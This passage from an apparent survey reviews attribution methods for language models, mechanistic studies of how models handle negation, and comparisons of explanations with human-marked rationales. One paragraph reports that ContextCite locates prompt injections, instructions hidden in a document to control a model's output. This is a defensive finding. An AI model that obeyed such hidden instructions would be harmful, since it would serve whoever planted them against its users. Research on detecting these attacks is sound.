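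Scoring larger units can avoid some of these problems. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) explains a generated statement by scoring sentences in the documents the model was given. It repeatedly masks a random half of the sentences, measures the log odds of the original statement, and fits a linear surrogate that sets most scores to zero. This works with few runs because a statement usually depends on few sentences. In one example, 32 maskings were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the effect, and removing both changed the output by about the sum of their separate effects.

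ContextCite matched or outperformed leave-one-out, attention, gradients and text similarity on question answering and summarisation, with models of up to 70 billion parameters. It also helped find prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a document to control the model's response. Across three sets of attacks, ContextCite gave the sentence with the hidden instruction the highest score in 85 to 99 per cent of cases. A single score per sentence is enough to find injections, because the user only needs to know where to look.

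This success seems to conflict with the low R² of additive fits on HotpotQA, a dataset both studies used. The difference is partly because Cohen-Wang and colleagues report the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, which can be high when a surrogate orders the maskings correctly but predicts the wrong values. They also used different models, deleted sentences instead of replacing them with a placeholder, and explained one statement at a time.

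Additive scores leave out how the evidence combines, even when they are assigned to whole sentences. One HotpotQA question asks which artist worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. ContextCite gave the top four sentences similar scores, between 1.46 and 1.82. The scores don't show whether the model needed several sentences together or whether any one would have been enough. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect linear surrogates to fail when several sentences repeat the same information, and suggest checking the surrogate on a few maskings not used to fit it.

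They also tried ContextCite on single words in DROP passages. It still matched or beat the other methods, but its rank correlations were lower than for sentences. They suggest that a statement may depend on a larger number of words than of sentences, or that words may depend on each other more strongly than sentences do. The low additive R² on DROP supports the second explanation. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* also applies ContextCite's method to individual tokens.

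*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, a method that scores whole sentences first, then divides only the top-scoring ones into phrases or words and scores the text again. This avoids the problem with "not good" only if the two words stay together as a phrase.

C-LIME, one of MExGen's scoring methods, is a version of LIME that masks only a few units at a time and uses five or ten maskings per unit. In a deletion test on news summaries by the model DistilBART, the area under the curve was 13.6 for C-LIME, 13.1 for leave-one-out and 9.4 for a version of SHAP designed for long texts. MExGen's methods beat this version of SHAP on seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. They also ranked the units more faithfully than the language models did when prompted to explain their own outputs. Leave-one-out was close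 behind the more elaborate methods throughout, so removing each unit once may be enough to find the most important ones.

### Reading a long list

Interactions improve the predictions but make the explanation longer. ProxySPEX needs about 200 coefficients to keep nearly all of its R² on sentiment and image captioning. For reviews of 64 to 127 words, SPEX found an average of 118 coefficients, or about one per word. Both papers acknowledge that lists of interactions are slow to read and need better displays.

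The coefficients are also hard to interpret directly. In the Fourier form of "not good", the coefficient for "good" is 0, the same as its Shapley value, even though the word affects the output. Kang and colleagues show how to convert the coefficients into scores that apply only when every word in a group is visible, which for "not good" are the earlier +2 for "good" and −4 for the pair. They recommend converting only after the search, because searching for these scores directly can amplify small errors in the outputs.

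A longer list can be easier to understand than a shorter one. "Never fails to impress" has two Fourier coefficients but four scores after conversion, and the four scores show that "never" and "fails" each reverse the praise alone but restore it together.

### Half-masked texts

The R² values above come from maskings that hide each word with probability one half. In a 400-word review, nearly all such maskings hide between 170 and 230 words. A high R² shows that an explanation predicts the output for these fragments, but not necessarily for the full text with one or two words removed. The test of SLALOM's numerical predictions deleted at most ten tokens, so its inputs were much closer to the original text.

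This choice can have a large effect. If each word of "not good" stays visible with a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the best additive fit has slopes of −3.6 for "not" and −1.6 for "good", close to the leave-one-out scores. Its R² rises from 0.5 to 0.92, although the classifier and the reversal are the same. The scores of −2 and 0, with the constant fitted to the half-masked texts, have an R² of only 0.34 on the new maskings.

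A high R² near the full text can therefore hide a reversal, because few of the maskings show "good" without "not". A low R² on half-masked texts can exaggerate the problem for someone who only cares about the effect of small edits. To compare R² between studies, readers need to know how many words each study masked and whether it fitted the scores to the same kind of maskings.

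## How language models compute negation internally

When a scoring method gives "not" a score near zero, the model may have ignored the word, in which case the score is right, or the model may have used the word and the method missed it. In the earlier examples, the fault was in the model for the small sentiment networks and in the heatmaps for Flan-T5.

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) calls explanations "undeniably bad" if they highlight features the model completely ignores. Leaving out a word the model uses is an equally serious error. Sarpong and Commey trace many failures of scoring methods to choices that researchers don't state, such as the baseline, so someone reading a highlight often can't tell which kind of error a low score reflects.

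*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) sorts language model errors by whether a heatmap of the input reveals them. The heatmap revealed most errors on three of the four benchmarks, but many errors on mathematics problems remained unexplained even after an analysis of influences inside the model. In one recurring pattern, the model gives too little relevance to critical tokens. This diagnosis comes from the relevance scores themselves, so it needs independent support, which researchers can get by changing a model's internal vectors and observing how the output changes.

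### Sensitive to "not" but often wrong

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) uses 648 pairs of prompts, made from 162 questions in four wordings each. For example, one prompt is "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a", and the other replaces "indeed" with "not". Each pair has two possible answers, here "frog" and "dog". A model is right on a prompt if it assigns the correct answer a higher logit (the raw score for a possible next token) than the other answer. Sensitivity is the share of pairs in which changing "indeed" to "not" shifts the difference between the logits towards "dog", by any amount.

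The six models have roughly 7 billion parameters each. All figures are percentages, and the last column comes from an experiment described below.

| Model | Right on positive prompts | Right on negated prompts | Sensitivity | Right on negated prompts, late attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
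| Gemma 2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

Suppose the logit of "dog" minus the logit of "frog" is −5 with "indeed" and −1 with "not". The model answers "frog" in both cases, but replacing "indeed" with "not" raises the difference by 4. A score of zero for "not" would therefore be a bad explanation, even though the answer stays the same. A score of +4 towards "dog" would be correct, but it wouldn't show that the model had handled the negation correctly.

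Because sensitivity ignores the size of the shift, Zhou and colleagues also checked the average shift, which was larger than in any of 500 repetitions with randomly chosen answer words. "Dog" is only one of many correct answers, so they also repeated the test with several answers per prompt. Accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 53 and 64 per cent, still far below that on positive prompts.

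### Shortcuts in the later layers

Zhou and colleagues suspected that attention in the later layers was promoting words associated with "amphibian" regardless of the negation. To test this, they restricted each token's attention to itself and the first token, a marker with no meaning of its own, so that attention heads could not bring in information from the rest of the prompt. This change is milder than it sounds, because the final token already gave these two positions between 64 and 80 per cent of its attention.

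Applying the restriction from a chosen layer to the end of the network raised accuracy on negated prompts by 8 to 21 percentage points. The best starting layer was always in the second half of the network, and starting there kept accuracy on positive prompts close to normal. So some late attention interferes with how these models handle negation.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the failures come from this competition rather than a lack of ability. The evidence only partly supports this, since answers to about a third of the negated prompts were still wrong at the best layer. They also chose that layer by its accuracy on the same prompts, so the gains look slightly larger than they would on new prompts.

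OLMo 2's accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early in training and then partly recovered. This fits a bias towards the positive answer that forms early in training better than it fits guessing, which could also explain why the models' accuracy was near 50 per cent.

### Building a representation of "not gas"

A model could handle "not gas" by suppressing words related to gas. Or it could build a representation of the whole phrase that promotes words such as "solid". Zhou and colleagues looked for both mechanisms in Llama 3.1 and Mistral. In Llama, which has 32 layers, the process is roughly as follows:

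1. Early attention copies information about "not" to the position of "gas". By layer 4, a simple linear classifier can tell almost perfectly from the vector at that position whether the phrase is negated.
2. Attention around layer 14 carries information about the phrase to the final position, where the model predicts the next word. Restricting attention there makes accuracy on negated prompts drop sharply, while restricting it around layer 17, where the shortcuts are, improves accuracy.
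3. Feed-forward networks in later layers turn this information into particular answers.

The researchers interpreted the output of the attention layers by converting it directly into scores for words. "Not gas" promoted "solid", "not in Asia" promoted "America", and "not located near the ocean" promoted "inland". Another language model judged whether the ten most promoted words in each of nine layers were related to the negated phrase. It found at least one related word for more than 80 per cent of the prompts. When it checked the most suppressed words in the same way, it found words related to the original concept for more than 30 per cent of the prompts.

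Zhou and colleagues conclude that both mechanisms operate and construction is the main one. The 80 per cent figure comes from a lenient count, in which any of up to 90 words per prompt could match. The comparison with suppression is more informative because both counts used the same rule, although related words may be easier to recognise among promoted words than among suppressed ones. The restriction experiments are stronger evidence that the middle layers matter, because they change the model's answers.

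Construction is also the clearest internal counterpart of an interaction between words. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", "Colosseum" and "country" can each add support for "Italy" independently. "Not" can apply to any concept, so it supports no particular answer on its own, and "solid" comes from combining "not" with "gas".

### When the correction is too weak

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, give a different account. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, such as "What is the capital of Spain?", and asked them again with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" added. Six open-weight models gave a new answer in only 29 to 63 per cent of cases and otherwise repeated the original one. Models repeated their answer more often when they had been more confident in it. Some of the negated questions are strange, so a model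 might answer "Madrid" because it treats the "not" as a mistake.

In Gemma 3 12B, negation first affected the positions of words such as "the capital of", which passed the effect on to the end of the prompt. The direct path from "not" to the final position had little effect, about 1.3 per cent on the study's measure. A score based on attention from the final position to "not" could therefore be low even when the word determines the answer. Methods that mask the word avoid this problem because masking removes its effect along every path.

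When the model handled negation correctly, one attention head reduced its attention to words such as "Spain" from 36.3 to 8.6 per cent. When the model failed, this attention fell only from 38.1 to 17.2 per cent. Doubling the negation-related changes in selected neurons corrected about 41 per cent of the failures. In many of these cases, therefore, the negation had affected the model's computation, but too weakly to change the answer from "Madrid".

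Yoon and colleagues found that the neurons promoted the same few alternatives within a category, such as "Paris" for capitals, largely regardless of which answer the model had to exclude. This works badly when one of those alternatives is the answer to exclude. They attribute the weakness to the correction itself, whereas Zhou and colleagues attribute it to competing attention in later layers. Differences in the questions may partly explain this disagreement. A model can construct natural opposites for "not gas", but "not the capital of Spain" excludes only one city.

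A component's role can also change with the test sentences. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) traced the effect of negation in GPT-2 Small mainly to a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6. Disabling these heads made the model less sensitive to negation on the paper's own sentences but slightly more sensitive on an outside set of 360 pairs. The heads clearly influence how the model handles negation, but this reversal makes it hard to assign them a fixed function.

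Nearly all of these experiments use small models with openly available weights, because researchers need access to the internal vectors. These models' error rates don't describe the strongest current systems. Yoon and colleagues also tested two closed models, but only by their answers, so the results don't show how those models compute negation. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in 48.0 per cent of cases and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3 per cent, so closed models repeat answers too.

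### Matching events and comparing signs

In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) study natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a claim is true, false or undetermined given some statements. If the statement is "John did not visit PlaceA", the claim "John visited PlaceA" is false. The claim "John visited PlaceB" is undetermined with or without the negation.

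Doan and colleagues propose that models compute two things separately. Event matching is whether a statement and the claim describe the same event, and relative polarity is whether both are affirmative or negated, or only one is negated. Let p be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one, and let m be 1 if the events match and 0 if they don't. The hypothesis is that the answer depends on

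r = Σ mᵢ × pᵢ × p(claim)

where the sum runs over the statements. The answer is "true" if r = +1, "false" if r = −1 and "undetermined" if r = 0. At most one statement matches the claim.

Multiplication makes this a pure interaction. If a matching statement and claim both contain "not", r is +1. Removing either one changes r to −1, but removing both leaves it at +1. The Shapley value of each "not" is therefore 0, like that of "good" in "not good", and a reader could wrongly conclude that the model ignored negation.

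The researchers tested the hypothesis on Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini. In one experiment, each prompt had one statement that matched the claim and two distractors about other events. The researchers added or removed a negation in one statement at a time and measured the change in the logit of "true" minus the logit of "false". For Qwen3-8B, the average change was 14.29 for the matching statement and 0.39 for a distractor, a ratio of 37. For Phi-4 Mini, the changes were 10.19 and 0.66, a ratio of about 15. This experiment checks what "not" applies to, which the usual deletion tests do not.

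These are results about behaviour, and a model could produce them in other ways. Doan and colleagues therefore used interchange interventions:

1. They run the model on a base prompt, for example one where a matching statement and claim are both affirmative, so the answer is "true".
2. They run it on a source prompt where one of the two sentences is negated.
3. They copy part of an internal vector from the source run into the base run, leaving the rest unchanged.
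4. They check whether the answer changes to "false", as the hypothesis predicts.

An optimisation procedure finds the 64 directions in the vector to copy, without changing the model. These directions might simply carry the source's answer. To rule this out for the claim's polarity, one control reverses both sentences in the source. This leaves the source's answer unchanged, but copying only the claim's polarity should still change the base answer. The table gives the percentage of predicted answers for the control with the lowest result.

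| What the copied part should carry | Phi-4 Mini, end of claim | Phi-4 Mini, answer position | Qwen3-8B, end of claim | Qwen3-8B, answer position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity of the statement | 68.3 | 41.7 | 70.2 | 15.3 |
| Polarity of the claim | 77.0 | 52.4 | 88.1 | 13.3 |
| Relative polarity | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 99.3 |
| Event matching | 88.4 | 68.9 | 90.7 | 62.9 |

The separate polarities are easiest to identify at the end of the claim and much harder to identify by the answer position, especially in Qwen3-8B. This is consistent with a model that first represents both polarities and then keeps mainly the result of comparing them. The near-perfect figures for relative polarity are weaker evidence than they appear, because when the events match, relative polarity is the same as the choice between "true" and "false". Doan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate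 the two.

A better test of the hypothesis starts with a claim that matches no statement, so the answer is "undetermined". The researchers copied event matching from one source and relative polarity from another, whose own answer was also "undetermined". Copying both produced the predicted "true" or "false" in 63 to 98 per cent of cases, while copying only one did so in at most 12.5 per cent, which shows that the two parts interact.

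### Where the learned parts transfer

The part that carries relative polarity does not have the same meaning in every context. Doan and colleagues copied it from prompts without a matching event into prompts with one. When the two relative polarities agreed, the answer should have stayed the same, but it did so in at most 13.5 per cent of cases. When the polarities differed, the answer reversed more than 99 per cent of the time, as predicted, though this is weak evidence if copying nearly always changes the answer. These results also complicate the joint experiment, which took relative polarity from prompts without a match.

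The directions transferred much better between ways of expressing negation. The researchers had found them using only "did not", but they worked at least 98 per cent of the time with "never", "failed to" and three other forms. On 620 examples from MNLI, a collection of more natural sentence pairs, copying relative polarity moved the preference between "true" and "false" as predicted in 84 to 95 per cent of cases. Qwen3-8B answered 80 per cent of these examples correctly and Phi-4 Mini 55 per cent.

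The hypothesis covers only simple sentences. It treats "No one visited PlaceA" and "John visited PlaceA" as different events, so it predicts "undetermined" even though the claim is false.

Doan and colleagues also screened five other models, and four of them did badly when the events didn't match. For Gemma 2 9B, negating the matching statement had only 1.1 times the effect of negating a distractor, and it moved the output in the right direction only 41 per cent of the time. Similar scores for "not" in both statements would accurately reflect this model's failure. Yet Zhou and colleagues found that Gemma 2 was sensitive to negation in 97.5 per cent of the pairs they tested. A model's success or failure with negation on one task is therefore poor evidence of how it handles negation on another.

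### Adding and removing negation in translation

In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) studied six open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters while the models translated sentences. They wrote minimal pairs in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". For each language, they subtracted the model's internal vector for the positive sentence from its vector for the negative one, then averaged the differences over 150 pairs to get a direction that should represent negation.

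Adding this direction to the vectors of a positive sentence made the model produce a negated translation in 60 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the model and language. Subtracting it from the vectors of a negative sentence removed the negation in 75 to 100 per cent. These figures count only translations that preserved the rest of the content. Random directions of the same length never added a negation in the typical run and removed one at most 8 per cent of the time, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the effect.

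The direction from English sentences also worked on the other languages, adding negation in 48 to 100 per cent of cases and removing it in 77 to 99 per cent. The models therefore seem to share much of their representation of negation across languages that express it quite differently. Without intervention, they preserved negation in at least 93 per cent of translations to or from English. Translation may be easier than the tasks above because the model can carry a negation into the new sentence without working out what it implies.

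The direction seems to represent more than the word "not". Some Chinese negations became English words such as "unwilling", and subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 30 of 44 such cases, for example from "unwilling" to "want".

Nguyen and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which describe an internal vector as a sum of a few recurring patterns called features. A single feature was enough to control negation in most cases. In Gemma 3 4B, this feature was active mainly on words such as "not", while in Llama 3.1 8B it was mainly active on other words in negated sentences. Information about negation had therefore spread beyond the negation word, as in the experiments with "not gas".

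They also tested how well a linear classifier could detect negation in the vectors. It was perfectly accurate over a much wider range of layers than adding or subtracting the direction worked well in. A model can contain information about negation at a layer where changing that information has little effect on the output, so detecting it doesn't show that the model uses it there.

### Reading the score for "no" as understanding

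Vu and Sheshappanavar (2025), in *Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning*, treat a word score as a measure of understanding. They studied CheXagent, a model that finds chest X-rays matching a written description. It often retrieved images of pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, when the description said there was none. Vu and Sheshappanavar trained two new versions of the model, using pairs of opposite descriptions and images for the second.

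They used an unspecified gradient-based method to score the negation word. The score was 0.107 in the original model, 0.112 in the first new version and 0.127 in the second. They interpret the original model's score as a sign of poor sensitivity to negation and the increases as signs of improved sensitivity.

The scores are weak evidence for this. Vu and Sheshappanavar do not report how much the scores vary between prompts or training runs, so a rise of 0.005 may be noise. If the scores, which they call relative, are shares of a total, the average in a nine-token prompt would be 0.111, and 0.107 would not be especially low. The gradient for a word can also be low when the model depends heavily on that word, as the plateau example showed.

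The retrieval results are better evidence because they measure what the model does. Accuracy on negated and mixed descriptions rose by about 10 per cent in the first version and nearly 15 per cent in the second, while accuracy on positive descriptions fell slightly. The test used 99 descriptions and 70 images, half of which showed an effusion.

Even this improvement doesn't show that the model learned to reverse the meaning of "effusion". The training covered only one condition, so the model could have learned to associate "no" with images of lungs without fluid. Testing the model on "no change in the effusion" would help distinguish these possibilities, because the phrase contains "no" but implies that fluid is present. A model that had only learned the association would tend to retrieve images without fluid.

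## Comparison with human readers

Vu and Sheshappanavar assumed that a model that understands negation should give "no" a high score. Many evaluations apply the same reasoning on a larger scale. Researchers ask people to mark the words that justify a label, then check whether a method gives those words high scores. In tests of this kind, SLALOM matched marked words in restaurant reviews, and SPEX matched marked sentences in HotpotQA. Other researchers show people finished highlights and study how they interpret them.

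### Instructions and marked words

Researchers call the marked words rationales. DeYoung and colleagues required a rationale to contain enough evidence to support the label, but not necessarily all the evidence. In the film reviews, the original annotators marked between 7 and 10 per cent of the text. When DeYoung and colleagues asked other people to mark all the evidence, the share rose to 19 per cent. A method that highlights evidence the original annotators left out scores lower, even if the model used that evidence.

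The annotation rules for e-SNLI have similar effects. e-SNLI adds marked words to SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators had to mark at least one word in each sentence of a contradiction, but could mark words only in the second sentence of a neutral pair. If a model relies on the first sentence when it labels a pair neutral, a faithful explanation will highlight words that annotators were not allowed to mark.

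For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, and three crowd workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. If most chose hateful or offensive, two or three workers marked the words that could justify the label. Some of these workers hadn't chosen that label, so they may have been justifying one they disagreed with. The workers marked about 5.5 tokens per post, and the average post had 23.4.

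HateXplain's annotators did not mark any words in the normal posts. A post can contain a slur and still be harmless because the writer quotes or rejects it, but the dataset does not show which words make such a post harmless. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) describes a similar gap in a collection of tweets labelled for sentiment. The neutral tweets have no marked words, so the study leaves them out of its main version of the data.

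Annotators also disagree with one another. DeYoung and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect. It was 0.71 for film reviews and 0.74 for e-SNLI. Hate speech is more subjective. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) uses a similar scale and gives 0.42 for HateXplain's labels and 0.49 for its marked words. The corresponding figures were 0.75 and 0.62 for a collection of Portuguese comments annotated by two experts.

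Some of HateXplain's labels may be wrong. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a model that disagreed with the label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers reviewed these posts and judged 335 of the labels problematic. They reviewed only the posts in dispute, so this result doesn't give an error rate for the whole dataset. *X-MuTeST* (2026) collected word-level marks for hate speech in Hindi, Telugu and English because there are few alternatives to HateXplain.

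### Measuring the overlap

If a method selects a fixed set of words, the simplest measures are precision, the share of the selected words that people marked, and recall, the share of the marked words that the method selected. The F1 score combines them. DeYoung and colleagues also use intersection over union, which divides the number of words in both sets by the number in either, and count a selected passage as a match if this ratio is above 0.5.

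Suppose an annotator marks "not good" in "The film was not good" and a method selects only "not". Precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. Intersection over union is 1/2, so the selection just fails to count as a match. The scores would be the same if the method had selected only "good", so these measures don't distinguish the negation from the word it negates.

For methods that score every word, one can lower a threshold from the highest score to the lowest and record precision P and recall R at each step. Average precision is

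AP = Σ (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁) × Pᵢ

The table gives the average precision of two sets of scores for the classifier that reverses "good". Words are ranked by the absolute size of their scores, and words with equal scores enter the ranking together.

| What the annotator marks | Leave-one-out (−4, −2) | Shapley value (−2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "good" | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| "not good" | 1.0 | 0.7 |

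The choice of marks therefore decides whether the methods tie or leave-one-out wins, even though the classifier and the scores stay the same.

These marks, like the treebank's sentiment labels, would be the same for any classifier. Both methods correctly give "good" a score of 0 for the additive classifier, so both would get 0.7 if the annotator marked "not good". A method could score higher only by giving "good" a weight that it doesn't have in the classifier. DeYoung and colleagues therefore treat overlap with human marks as a measure of plausibility, and say that it doesn't establish whether the model relied on the marked words.

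### Whether people mark "not"

The published average lengths of marked passages give only indirect evidence about how people mark negated phrases. The average is 7.7 tokens in the film reviews, so a passage that marks a negated phrase probably includes both "not" and the word it negates. In e-SNLI the average is 1.8 tokens, which is short enough that annotators may have marked either word alone.

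Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, examined which parts of speech people mark in e-SNLI. The five most common are nouns, verbs, adjectives, prepositions and determiners. Grammatical taggers usually label "not" as a particle, which is not one of the five. This may be because annotators prefer to mark the negated word, or because the sentences contain few negations.

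The content words that annotators mark most often in HateXplain are mainly slurs and names of groups. The top three for hateful posts occur in 30 per cent of them, and the top three for offensive posts occur in 47 per cent. A method could therefore score fairly well by finding a few words that are usually abusive, without capturing any effect of context.

### Single tokens, pairs and spans

If people often mark phrases, explanations that score phrases might agree with them better. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) compared scores for single tokens, pairs of tokens, and pairs of spans (runs of neighbouring tokens). They tested the transformers BERT and BART on SNLI and on FEVER, where the model checks a claim against a piece of evidence. They derived each kind of explanation using three methods,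 Shapley values, attention and Integrated Gradients, giving 12 combinations of dataset, model and method.

Each pair joins a token in one half of the input to a token in the other, such as a word in the claim to a word in the evidence. "Not" and "good" in the same sentence could therefore never form a pair, although a single span could contain both. The Shapley version of the pair score also doesn't measure interaction as defined earlier. It sums each token's contributions only over the sets that already contain the other token, then averages the two sums. Two tokens that each add 2 to the output independently get a pair score of +1, although their interaction is zero.

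An algorithm groups strongly linked tokens into spans, and each span pair's score comes from the token pairs inside it. Since spans contain more tokens, Sun and colleagues gave every kind of explanation the same number of tokens in each test.

The first property Sun and colleagues measured was faithfulness. Comprehensiveness here is how often masking the top tokens changes the predicted label. On this measure, single tokens did best in 7 of the 12 combinations and token pairs in the other 5. On sufficiency, span pairs did best in 7 and single tokens in 3. They attribute the poor comprehensiveness of spans to extra words that make a span easier to read but don't affect the prediction. This fits the design of the test, since every extra word uses up part of the fixed number of tokens.

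The second property was agreement with people. The table shows average precision in per cent, as a mean over the three methods, with the result for random choices in brackets.

| Task and model | Single tokens | Token pairs | Span pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, BERT | 74.6 (76.3) | 75.9 (75.0) | 76.8 (77.0) |
| SNLI, BART | 70.0 (73.3) | 82.3 (75.3) | 79.7 (70.0) |
| FEVER, BERT | 58.7 (63.1) | 68.2 (65.9) | 69.3 (67.5) |
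| FEVER, BART | 56.4 (60.9) | 67.1 (68.1) | 68.1 (69.5) |

Pairs and spans matched human annotations more closely than single tokens did in every row. But single tokens did worse than random choices, and pairs and spans were clearly better than random only for BART on SNLI. On FEVER, even random pairs and spans did better than the single-token methods. The researchers took the reference tokens for FEVER from human annotations of pairs, which may favour explanations made of pairs.

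Sun and colleagues also checked whether the explanations connected the same words that people had connected. The best result was 57.4 per cent, for span pairs from attention in BERT on SNLI, compared with 33.8 for random span pairs. With the same model on FEVER, token pairs from Shapley values got 4.0 per cent, compared with 10.2 for random pairs. Finding the words people had marked was easier than connecting them as people did, and readers need those connections to know what "not" applies to.

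The third property, simulatability, is how much an explanation helps someone predict the model's output. A second neural network took the place of the human reader. Span pairs helped it most in the majority of combinations, raising F1 by up to 7.9 points, though the largest single gain, 8.3 points, came from single-token Shapley values. People may not benefit in the same way, since a network can learn to use patterns that people wouldn't notice.

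The last property was complexity, the entropy of the scores:

−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the absolute score of item i divided by the total. Span pairs and single tokens had similar complexity, generally lower than that of token pairs. Sun and colleagues suggest that explanations with low entropy are easier to understand. For "not good", the Shapley values have an entropy of 0 because "not" has the whole total, while the leave-one-out scores have an entropy of 0.64. The Shapley values therefore count as simpler, but only because they hide the effect of "good".

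Sun and colleagues conclude that the most faithful explanations may be less plausible to users. Their results support this when faithfulness is measured by comprehensiveness, but not when it is measured by sufficiency, on which span pairs usually scored best.

### Counting by phrase

Kamp and colleagues instead kept the single-token scores of six methods and counted a phrase as selected if it contained any of a method's top tokens. They used DistilBERT trained on e-SNLI. Agreement between methods rose from 0.61 when they compared tokens to 0.69 when they compared phrases, on a scale where 0.5 is complete disagreement. For random selections, it rose from 0.54 to 0.57.

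Some of the disagreement between methods therefore came from selecting different words in the same phrase. The plain gradient selected the noun in 1,951 phrases such as "the dog", and gradient × input selected the determiner in 899 of them. But the methods agreed with people about as much on phrases as on tokens. This doesn't contradict the results of Sun and colleagues, who used methods that score pairs and spans instead of regrouping scores for single tokens.

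Counting by phrase is reasonable for "the dog", where the determiner adds little. For "not good", it would treat a method that picks "not" and one that picks "good" as fully agreeing. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between a modifier and the word it modifies can matter a lot in other tasks.

They also cautiously propose that agreement between methods is a sign of faithfulness, since findings confirmed by different methods are more likely to be correct. But methods can agree because they share a limitation, as when the Shapley value and the evenly weighted linear fit both give "good" a score of 0.

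### Slurs and their context

*DMDINTEL* (Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov, 2026) compares Integrated Gradients with a new method on HateXplain. The new method treats the internal vectors a model produces while reading a text as a system changing over time. It extracts the main patterns of change and scores each token by how far it moves the vector along them. The table shows results for both methods on hateful posts. Recall covers the top ten tokens, and the last two columns show how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost when the researchers masked the top tokens.

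| Model | Recall, Integrated Gradients | Recall, DMDINTEL | Accuracy lost, Integrated Gradients | Accuracy lost, DMDINTEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.60 | 0.64 | 50.7 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.60 | 0.64 | 57.0 | 44.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.62 | 0.65 | 34.8 | 44.5 |

Joshi and colleagues infer that Integrated Gradients focuses on a few explicit slurs and misses words that matter because of their context. But the differences in recall are small, and these totals don't show which words a method missed. The two methods also ranked the reference words almost equally well.

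Even if the inference is right, it may reflect how the classifiers behave. If a classifier reacts mainly to slurs, a faithful explanation should give slurs high scores, and adding contextual words would make it more plausible but less faithful. The masking test somewhat supports this reading. For Llama and Qwen, masking the words chosen by Integrated Gradients did more damage than masking those chosen by DMDINTEL, although DMDINTEL agreed better with the reference.

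The reference words came from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, not from HateXplain's annotators. Joshi and colleagues had the model rank up to 20 important words per text, leaving out stop words (very common words such as "the"). One negative product review includes the phrase "wasnt worth the hassle", and GPT-4.1's list for it contains "worth" and "hassle" but not "wasnt". A method that highlighted "wasnt" would get no credit for it, even though that word makes "worth" part of a complaint.

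Two people also ranked the words in 100 texts per dataset. Joshi and colleagues compared the rankings using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top places. For hateful posts, the overlap was 0.62 between the two people and 0.54 between the people and GPT-4.1. The reference is therefore a fair approximation of human opinion, but differences of a few points in recall could easily depend on who made the list.

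### What people see in a highlight

Readers still have to interpret a set of scores, even a faithful one. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people perceive the importance that a highlight shows. In their first study, 50 crowd workers each saw 150 short English sentences from reviews, with the words in shades of red. The workers were told that the colours showed each word's influence on a sentiment classifier. In each sentence, they rated how important one word had been to the model, from 1 to 7.

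The colours were in fact random. If people simply read off the colour, the other features of a word should make no difference to its rating. Schuff and colleagues analysed the 7,442 usable ratings with a generalised additive mixed model, which describes the perceived importance as a sum of curves:

perceived importance = f₁(colour) + f₂(word length) + f₃(sentence length) + … + participant + sentence

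The analysis uses the data to estimate the shape of each curve and the thresholds that turn perceived importance into a rating from 1 to 7. It also includes terms for combinations of factors. The last two terms in the formula allow for people who generally give high ratings and for unusual sentences.

Colour had by far the strongest effect on ratings. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell, were lower in longer sentences, and rose as the session went on. A word's rating also depended on how its colour ranked against the colours of the other words in the sentence. Words with strong positive or negative sentiment got higher ratings for the same colour, which suggests that people mixed in their own view of what should matter. One participant gave a full stop only a 3 despite its red colour, because they couldn't see why it would be important.

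This could distort how readers interpret the colours in a negated phrase. If "not" and "good" had the same colour, readers might consider "good" more important because it is longer and has a clear sentiment of its own. The experiment didn't test this case.

A second study, with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, again found effects of word length, sentence length and time. A third, with 60 participants, used real Integrated Gradients scores. Only word length distorted ratings in all three studies. Sentiment had an effect only in the first, so it is less certain that readers' own views of the words influence their ratings.

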